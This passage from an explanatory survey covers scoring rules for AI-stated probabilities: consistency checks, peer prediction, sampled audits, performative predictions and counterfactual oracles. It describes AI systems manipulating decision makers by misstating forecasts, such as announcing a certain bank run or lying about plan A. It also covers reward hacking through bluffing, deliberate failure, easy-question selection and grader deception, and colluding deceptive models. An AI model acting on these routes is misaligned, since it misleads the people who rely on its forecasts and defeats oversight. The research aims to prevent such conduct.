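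| A computation nobody has run | Is the 87,653rd digit of π even? | Whether someone could profit by betting against the probability |
| An expert panel | Is this long proof sound? | The probability, on a random sample that the panel judges |
| Nothing available | Would a war have started if the other candidate had won? | Consistency, or agreement with other answerers |

Questions settled by an answer key or a later event need no new scoring methods, although scoring a forecast about 2040 means a long wait. The other three kinds of question need different methods, some of which are also useful for forecasts that take years to resolve.

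### What a probability means before the computation is done

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In classical logic, any statement implies every true statement, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

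In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard for reasoners with limited computation. Every day, the reasoner publishes probabilities for mathematical statements. Each probability is the price, in dollars, of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow theorem prover gradually releases proven statements. Traders use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell.

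A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all the assignments of truth values that the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows at most polynomially with n, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this limit isn't crucial.

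For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. The theorem prover soon proves the statement, so a trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10.

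The reasoner can be uncertain because the traders are limited. A trader who could instantly compute any digit of π would beat everyone. But if no efficient strategy can predict the digits, the reasoner's probability that the nth digit is a 7 must approach 10% as n grows. A probability for an uncomputed fact is then a price from which no efficient strategy can keep profiting. This resembles outcome indistinguishability, with traders in place of testers.

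Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change gradually with the price. Otherwise, a statement such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

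The resulting reasoner can recognize patterns long before it has proofs of them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run. The reasoner learns to assign, by day n, a probability near 1 to the nth output being one of these, even if the theorem prover needs far longer to confirm it.

However, the criterion is not a usable test of an AI because its guarantees apply only in the long run. A reasoner could publish nonsense for a million days and still meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Developers can instead look for bets that would make money against an AI's current answers.

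### Consistency scoring

If an AI gives a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6 each, and treats these as fair prices, it would pay 1.20 for two bets that together return 1. It would lose 0.20 whether or not the claim is true.

Changing both answers to 0.5 would also improve the AI's proper scores, lowering its total Brier loss from 0.52 to 0.50 and its total log loss from 1.43 to 1.39, again whichever claim is true. We can therefore tell from an inconsistency that better probabilities exist, even though we can't tell from it which claim is true.

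In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking a model's answers for consistency when people can't verify that they are correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market based on the log score. This equals the guaranteed improvement in the total log score, which is 0.04 in the example above. The paper counts a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the violation from giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also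 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but their violation is 0.057.

The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and had known outcomes, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. The table shows results for some of the checks, with website questions first and news questions second in each cell.

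| Check | Requirement | How often o1-mini failed | Correlation between inconsistency and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
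| All ten combined | | | 0.62, 0.49 |

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, and the conditional check predicted accuracy best. But this may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better on all kinds of tasks. Error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for all ten checks combined. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in forecasts, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for the ten checks combined. These figures come from a small set of forecasters that are now two years old.

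Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, such as the negation of the original, and adjusted its forecasts to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy, as measured by Brier scores.

Consistency is a risky training reward. An AI that always says 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Even an AI that passes every check can be badly wrong. If it gives 0.9 to a false claim and 0.1 to the claim's negation, no bet against it is certain to profit, so consistency scoring can't detect the error.

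### Does confidence survive rewording?

A simpler consistency test is to change the wording and see whether the AI's confidence changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of obtaining confidence from 11 language models on factual questions. They reworded the instructions but not the questions, for example changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also compared the confidence in sampled answers with the same meaning and in answers with different meanings.

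Most methods gave similar results under rewording. On PopQA, the confidence that models stated in words varied by a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across instructions. But the ECE of that stated confidence was 0.61, so the models were consistently and badly overconfident.

Most methods also gave nearly the same confidence to two incompatible answers from a model to the same question, even though at most one can be right. One method reads confidence from the network before the model has written an answer, so it can't distinguish between answers.

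Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that a predictor can do well on ordinary measures while ignoring the answer. Their predictor, which based its confidence only on how hard each question was, had an ECE of 0.01. It also gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones 83% of the time, because easy questions have more right answers. Such a predictor can help users decide which questions to trust an AI on, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

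Small average changes in stated confidence can still affect decisions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asked models for their confidence in the same fixed answers using equivalent prompts. Confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and changing the prompt moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A user who acted only on answers above that threshold would have treated those answers differently depending on the prompt.

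### Scoring answerers by each other's reports

If several people or models answer the same question, their answers can be compared. Rewarding agreement alone would give those with unusual views a reason to hide them. *Peer prediction* tries to reward honest answers by using the information each answer gives about the others.

The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. A respondent who gives answer k scores

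log(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the actual share of respondents who gave answer j, yⱼ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is this respondent's prediction. The first part rewards answers that are *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the group predicted. The second part is a log score for the respondent's prediction of the group's answers, and it is highest when that prediction is exactly right.

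Suppose many reviewers read a proof. They all start out thinking that either 90% or 50% of them will find it convincing, and that the two are equally likely. Each reviewer then treats their own reaction as evidence, so a convinced reviewer expects 76% of the others to be convinced, while an unconvinced one expects 57%. The table shows the average for the first part of the score in a large group where everyone else is honest.

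| Reviewer's real view | Score for saying "convinced" | Score for saying "unconvinced" |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| Unconvinced | −0.19 | 0.20 |

Honesty is the better strategy in both cases. If reviewers were rewarded for agreeing with each other, the unconvinced reviewer would do better to lie, because most of the others are probably convinced. Under the truth serum, the reviewer's own doubt is a reason to think that doubt is more common than the group expects.

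This argument assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, that they treat their own view as evidence about other people's, that the group is large, and that everyone else is honest. Other arrangements can be stable too. For yes/no questions, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe scores as well as an honest one.

### Trials with language models

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to stop a model from changing its answers to suit the user. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on true/false questions presented along with a user's opinion, without using an answer key. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, and these served as the group of respondents.

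On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Each version of the method was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The benefit disappeared when the researchers rewarded only surprisingly common answers, so the predictions were essential.

If all 64 responses in a group agree and predict that agreement with certainty, each gets a reward of 0, so the reward can't move the model away from that answer. Two training runs ended up in this state. Mytsyk and colleagues also rely on the model starting out mostly honest, since the reward doesn't distinguish honest answers from systematically reversed ones.

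Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to longer answers from several models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the log probability:

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

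The scores were less reliable for judging individual answers. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 using the best expert and −0.16 using the largest, compared with 0.24 for direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model. Such correlations tend to be low because an answer can only be right or wrong. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method was therefore least reliable in some of the fields where answers are hardest to check by other means.

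Peer prediction is also vulnerable to collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or more were. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable, but Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover participants who coordinate their lies.

Even without collusion, answerers can share an error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model. When the researchers sampled three more answers to each question, all three repeated the error in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. Using different models can help if they make different mistakes, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) identifies as the decisive condition for using agreement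 between models as a check. But models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same myths. Every model can then give the same false answer consistently, even when the question is reworded, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the group.

### Checking a random sample

An expert panel can supply evidence to score answers against, but it can't judge every answer. Suppose an AI states the probability that three specialists, given a week, would judge a proof sound. The developer sends a random 2% of the proofs to specialists, scores the AI's answers on those proofs with the Brier score, and gives the remaining answers no penalty.

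Random selection preserves the incentive to be honest. If r is the chance of a check, q the stated probability and p the AI's real belief about the verdict, the expected penalty is

r × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The chance r multiplies the penalty equally for every q the AI could state, so q = p is still best, whether the panel checks 2% of the answers or all of them. The AI must not know in advance which answers the panel will check, or it could be careful only with those. The panel must also judge without seeing the AI's probability, since the AI could otherwise influence the outcome.

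The incentive fails if the chance of a check depends on the stated probability. Suppose the panel checks only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%. An AI that is 90% sure and says so has an expected penalty of 0.09 if the panel checks, but it can avoid any penalty by saying 79%. The developer can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the chance that the panel checks that answer. The panel can then check confident answers more often, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked. But if that chance is only 1%, the correction multiplies the penalty by 100, which makes the training signal very noisy.

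The same method works for computations, since a developer can run a random sample of them and score the AI's probabilities against the results.

The number of checks needed to estimate the average score well hardly depends on the total number of answers. If an AI always says 70% and is calibrated, 200 random checks estimate its average Brier loss of 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.013, even if it has answered a million questions. Rare errors are much harder to find. If one answer in a thousand is disastrously wrong, there is an 82% chance that 200 random checks will find none of them.

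Scoring against a panel also can't reveal the panel's own errors, because the AI scores best by predicting the verdict, as with any other grader. The developer can send a random sample of the verdicts to a slower or more expert panel, which may make fewer mistakes. But if no panel can judge a question, the answer will never be checked, so this method gives the AI no incentive to answer honestly. For such questions, the Scientist AI proposal instead aims to infer hidden truths from recorded claims.

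## What happens when an answer influences the outcome it predicts?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the answer doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. It holds for weather forecasts, but not for many other forecasts. If a navigation app announces the fastest route, so many drivers may take it that it becomes congested. If a trusted forecaster predicts high inflation, people may buy things early, which pushes prices up.

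Researchers call predictions that influence the outcomes they predict *performative predictions*, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a statement that performs an action, such as a promise.

A performative prediction is accurate if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches the probability of the event once people have heard the prediction. Some questions have no fixed point. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%, and the outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast above 50% makes the outbreak impossible and any other forecast makes it certain, so every forecast is wrong. If people's response changes only gradually with the forecast, there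 is at least one fixed point, but there may be several.

### The bank-run example

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability q, the probability of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, because the last term is zero there. The table gives the AI's expected quadratic score, which is 1 minus twice the Brier loss, so higher is better.

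| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Among the accurate answers, 10% and 90% score equally well, although 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and 90% probably ruins it. Both score better than 60%, because an honest forecaster gets a better score when the outcome is easier to predict. Under any strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between two others can't have the highest expected score, because the expected score for honest answers is a convex curve.

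The highest-scoring answer, 100%, is inaccurate. Announcing it exaggerates the danger by 5.4 percentage points but also makes the run more likely, and the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for exaggerating. An AI that chose its answers to maximize this score would therefore announce that a run was certain.

### How inaccurate is the best-scoring answer?

The bank run has several fixed points, but the same incentive exists when there is only one. In one model from Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, the probability moves a fraction of the way towards whatever the expert announces. Suppose it starts at 70% and moves a quarter of the way. The only accurate answer is 70%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Announcing 80% raises the real probability to 72.5% and lowers the expected loss to 0.205, the lowest the expert can achieve. If the probability instead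 moves halfway, the best announcement is 100%, and the real probability becomes 85%.

Chan also considers events that become less predictable after a confident forecast. For example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may not bother to vote. For such events, experts do best by understating the probability of the likelier outcome rather than exaggerating it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any strictly proper score can rank an inaccurate answer above an accurate one. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which that probability is the only fixed point, yet another answer scores better. If people's response varies smoothly with the answer and is drawn from a sufficiently spread-out random distribution, the best-scoring answer is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

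They also limit how large the error can be. Let L be the strength of influence, meaning the most that the real probability can move for each point of change in the announcement. For a yes/no question and the Brier score, the best announcement q satisfies

|q − f(q)| ≤ L × |q − 0.5|.

So with an influence of 0.1, the error is at most 5 percentage points. Chan's example reaches the limit exactly, because the gap between 80% and 72.5% is 0.075, which equals 0.25 × 0.3. The limit for the log score is 0.22L, less than half the Brier score's maximum of 0.5L. But an error of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%, where it can change the odds by a large factor.

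For yes/no questions, a suitable score can make the error as small as desired if the developer knows a limit on how strongly the answer influences the outcome. This requires penalties that grow exponentially across the range of probabilities. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and only a few cents for the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, so an AI trained on one may learn to predict well only in part of the range. The score they construct also favours the highest fixed point. In the bank example, it would reward an answer close to 90%, unless the developer reversed it to favour low probabilities.

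With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it. But the proven minimum is only about 1.3% of the strength of influence, so the theorem leaves open how well a carefully chosen score could do.

Their simulations suggest that the ordinary Brier score often does much worse than this minimum. They generated 1,000 random ways for announcements to influence an event with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring announcement for 948 of them. The average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and in a quarter of the cases it was above 0.138. The error depended more on how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities than on how strongly the announcement influenced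 the event. In every simulation, the real probabilities changed linearly with the announcement, and none was fitted to a real audience.

Another option is to penalize misreporting directly. Chan shows that when an expert is rewarded with a strictly proper score, adding a penalty for failed audits moves the expert's best answer closer to their true belief, but never all the way. Replacing the score with a flat fee and keeping the audit penalty makes honest reporting the expert's best strategy. But an audit needs evidence of what the expert believed, such as internal documents, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI.

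### Seeking a high score or fitting past outcomes

All these results assume that the answerer chooses the answer with the highest expected score, taking into account how the answer affects the outcome. An AI trained only to fit past data may not do this.

Suppose the newspaper's AI starts by announcing a 50% chance of a run. Runs then happen 47.6% of the time. The developer trains the next version on these outcomes with a strictly proper score. Because the outcomes are now fixed data, the best-fitting answer is 47.6%. Announcing 47.6% lowers the frequency of runs to 44.6%, announcing 44.6% lowers it to 41.0%, and the answers eventually settle at 10%. If the AI starts at 70%, the answers rise to 90%.

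In this process, each version moves to the frequency that the previous one produced, and the process stops when the answer matches the frequency it produces. No step compares the scores of different fixed points, so the starting answer decides whether the process stops at 10% or 90%. The 60% answer is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because a small deviation in either direction grows with each round.

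Retraining is guaranteed to settle from any starting point if the influence is below 1, but it may never settle if people react more strongly. In the social distancing example, people respond to a forecast of an outbreak by keeping their distance, which prevents it. The next version then forecasts no outbreak, people stop distancing, an outbreak follows, and the cycle repeats.

Gradient training behaves like retraining if it treats each observed outcome as given and adjusts the announced probability towards it. Ordinary training on the log score works this way. Reinforcement learning can behave differently, because it reinforces high-scoring answers whatever the reason for their scores. In the bank example, enough exploration would lead to announcing 100%, which scores best, but only if the answers affected outcomes during training. Chandak and colleagues trained their forecasting model with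 reinforcement learning, but on questions about events that had already happened, so its answers couldn't influence them.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider systems that settle on fixed points safer, since their answers are accurate and they don't select outcomes because they are predictable. But accurate answers don't necessarily prevent a bank run. A series of versions that starts at 70% ends up giving honest answers, and a run still follows nine times out of ten.

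Developers can also reward influence by accident. If they train many versions online and keep the one with the best total score, they favour versions whose answers make events more predictable, even if each version learned only by fitting outcomes. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that a model might search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or might start doing so once deployed where it recognizes its influence. Training that deliberately ignores the consequences of answers is meant to rule out such behaviour.

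### Scoring only answers that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the AI only on answers that nobody reads, to keep those answers from influencing the outcome. After the AI answers a question, a random draw occasionally "erases" the answer, so no person sees it. An automated system stores the erased answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Users see all the other answers, and the AI gets a reward of zero for those whatever happens.

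The AI's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer can't affect the event. The AI therefore does best by stating the probability the event would have if nobody read its answer. This resembles the expert panel's random checks in the previous section, except that the scored answers must also remain unread.

The drawback is that the answers people do read can be wrong. Suppose a run would have a 20% probability if the newspaper published no forecast. If the AI announces 20%, the real probability falls to 15.8%, according to the formula above.

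Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. They trained the network only on erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but remained substantial on published ones. For a company that would have made a profit of 6 without a published prediction, the network correctly predicted 6, but publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5.

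When a warning prevents the outcome it predicts, the resulting error is welcome. Someone who asks what will go wrong wants to know what would happen without the warning, so that they can prevent it. Rewarding a system for accurate public predictions would create an incentive to withhold warnings that people would act on, or to word them so that the predicted harm happened anyway.

Erasure works only for questions that the automated system can settle. An AI asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Users also need to avoid asking a second AI the same question after an erasure, because the first AI could then predict what happens once people read the second one's answer.

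The problem with a second AI can arise without anyone breaking the rules. A commenter on the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that several organizations might each build such a system to predict the stock market. When one system's answer is erased, people still read the others. If the systems' answers are similar, each system could learn that a confident prediction tends to come true. To prevent this, the organizations would have to erase their answers at the same time.

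Withholding answers is also a drawback, since some may be urgent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which the erasure happens only inside the model that the AI uses for planning, so users receive every answer. But the AI must be built to plan with a model that differs from the real world in this way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual designs are safer only to the degree that they make the AI ignore the consequences of its predictions, which depends on how the trained model represents the counterfactual.

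Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose letting the AI choose only from a short list of answers that developers consider safe. This limits an answer's influence, but whoever reads the answer can still act on it. If the list contains company names and the question is which share price will rise most, naming a company may be enough to make its price rise.

### Forecasts for each action

Announcements usually affect events through what people do in response, so a developer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. In the social distancing example, the AI could say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts are accurate whichever action the government chooses. Boeken and colleagues prove that accurate forecasts of this kind are guaranteed to exist only if the listed actions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.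 If the forecast also led people to stay at home on their own initiative, listing only the government's actions would not provide that guarantee.

This removes the forecast's influence on what happens after each action, but the forecast still influences which action people take. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how an AI can exploit this. Suppose a manager can choose plan A, with a 50% chance of success, or plan B, with a 25% chance. The manager will choose the plan with the higher forecast, and the AI receives the Brier score for that plan.

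| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Chosen plan | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.19 |

The AI's lie about plan A steers the manager to the worse plan, whose outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries plan A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can remove the incentive to lie if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

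The same difficulty affects *decision markets*, in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action. A market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the action that the decision maker takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

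Chen and colleagues show that strict incentives for honesty require the decision maker to take every action with some probability. The decision maker then divides the score by the probability of the action they took. In the project example, the manager might follow the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The AI's expected loss is then the sum of its expected losses on both plans, whichever looks better. That sum is 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.53 for the lie.

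The drawback is that the manager must knowingly choose the worse plan one time in ten. A hospital could hardly do this with a treatment it expected to be fatal. Choosing bad actions only very rarely would make the scores very noisy, as rare panel checks do. In a simulation, where choices can't hurt anyone, agents did learn from scores of this kind to pool their separate information for decisions (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*).

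### Changing what the score measures

Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility result, which makes no assumption about how forecasts affect the choice of action. Apart from trivial scores such as a constant, no score that depends only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken rewards accurate forecasts in every case. For example, any accurate forecast might lead people to choose an action whose outcome is hard to predict, while some inaccurate forecast leads them to choose one whose outcome is easy to predict. The AI then scores better by being inaccurate, even about the action people take. Boeken and colleagues also offer two ways around this result.

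If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts, the AI's reward can include the benefit the decision maker actually receives, plus a small proper score. In the project example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the proper score adds 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). Honest forecasts then have an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, compared with 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 for the lie. The proper score must be small enough that it can't make up for a worse decision, so the developer has to know the smallest difference in value between actions.

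The developer also has to express what they want as a number, which is difficult for most important decisions. The AI now has a stake in the outcome too, although much of the appeal of a system that only answers questions was that it wouldn't pursue goals in the world.

**Removing the reward for predictability.** The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is now the real probability after the announcement. An AI with influence can lower the second term by making the event more predictable. Boeken and colleagues therefore score only an estimate of the first term. For a yes/no question with two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, their estimate simplifies to

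(a₁ − q)(a₂ − q),

where each a is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its average is exactly (p − q)². With more outcomes, the estimate becomes less noisy.

If the newspaper could make the same announcement about many similar but independent banks, the expected loss would be zero at all three fixed points and 0.003 for an announcement of 100%. The AI would have no reason to prefer a bank run or exaggerate its probability, but also no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. The method can't score a forecast about a unique event, such as a particular election, because it needs at least two outcomes for each action.

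This score doesn't penalize lies about actions that nobody takes. In the project example, the AI no longer gains from steering the manager to plan B, but it could still give 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B with an expected loss of zero.

Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. If the outcome of each action doesn't depend on the forecast, a model fitted to data about those actions remains accurate after deployment. Boeken and colleagues prove that the next round of retraining leaves the model unchanged, instead of changing it step by step as in the bank example. However, the data must include the actions that people might take later.

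### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson solves this by asking two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and scoring each one by how much its ordinary score exceeds the others' average. With two predictors, one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Steering the decision maker towards a predictable action raises both predictors' ordinary scores equally, so it no longer helps either.

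Suppose both predictors tell the manager that plan A has a 20% chance and plan B 25%. Both get a score of zero. Suppose also that the manager goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one predictor switches to the honest 50% for plan A, the manager chooses plan A. The honest predictor's expected Brier loss is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest predictor gains 0.09, which makes the shared lie unstable.

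Hudson proves that, in every stable arrangement under these rules, the decision maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and all the predictors are honest about that action. This requires no random choices. Conversely, among scores that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. The method remains practical with many possible actions because the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask about the two halves, which would take about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

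The proof assumes all the predictors have the same information. If one knew more than its rival about an action, it could gain by steering the decision towards that action, since its score is its lead over the rival. Like the estimated Brier method, this scoring also rewards honesty about untaken actions only weakly, unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random among the actions they find acceptable.

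Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the networks learn from their influence on a simulated decision maker. With an ordinary log score, the networks became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the decision maker took. But after some early progress, their forecasts across all eight actions became less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

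In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which forecasts had no influence on decisions. Hudson suspects this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during zero-sum training. When the two versions made identical forecasts, zero-sum training worked about as well as removing the influence.

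## Are objectives that reward reported uncertainty harder to exploit?

A model exploits an objective if it gets more reward without giving more accurate or informative answers or reporting its uncertainty more honestly. How easily a model can do this depends on the objective's formula and on the method used to judge which answers are right.

The table compares the incentives under three objectives. The last column is for an objective that combines a bounded proper score for stated confidence with a bonus for correct answers, as in RLCR.

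| Route | Correctness only | Approval | Proper score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | Costs nothing | Pays if raters like confidence | Loses reward |
| Flattery | Doesn't pay with an independent answer key | Pays | Doesn't pay with an independent answer key |
| Deliberate failure | Doesn't pay | Rarely pays | Doesn't pay if the bonus is large enough |
| Choosing easy questions | Pays | Pays | Pays |
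| Deceiving the grader | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Influencing the outcome | Pays | Pays if raters reward forecasts that come true | Pays |

The clear advantage of proper scoring is that it penalizes bluffing. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right. Reporting 100% confidence instead of 10% doesn't change a correctness-only reward, but it lowers the expected RLCR reward from 0.01 to −0.8.

Proper scoring resists flattery no better than a correctness-only reward does, because in both cases the protection comes from checking answers against an answer key. Used alone, proper scoring also lets a model earn reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting low confidence (confidence reward hacking), but adding a bonus for correct answers removes that incentive.

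Under all three objectives, a model that can choose its questions, or the claims it makes in a long text, can score better by choosing easy ones. An honest answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected RLCR reward of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one that is 50% likely to be right. For yes/no forecasts, a developer can reduce this incentive by subtracting a fixed reference forecast's score on the same question. If the reference forecast is r and the model honestly reports p, the model's expected gain in Brier score is (r − p)². It gains nothing when both forecasts are 95%, but 0.09 when the reference is 50% and the model has good grounds for 80%.

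An AI's influence over outcomes is a problem for accuracy rewards as well as proper scores. In the bank-run example, an AI that announces that a run is certain is right 94.6% of the time, while one that announces there will be no run is right 91.9% of the time, so rewarding accuracy alone would also favour announcing the run.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader accepts every true answer and 20% of false ones. If an answer has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that the grader accepts it is

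0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

If an answer has a 60% probability of being marked right, the model does best under any strictly proper score by reporting 60%. That equals the probability that the answer is right only if the grader makes no mistakes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise defines its training target as the average mark that a verifier gives to answers with the same stated confidence.

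Evaluating the model with the same grader won't reveal the problem. If the model gives a thousand such answers at 60% confidence, the grader accepts about 600 of them and the model looks perfectly calibrated, although only about 500 are true. The distortion is largest for answers the model knows are false, for which it scores best by reporting 20% confidence.

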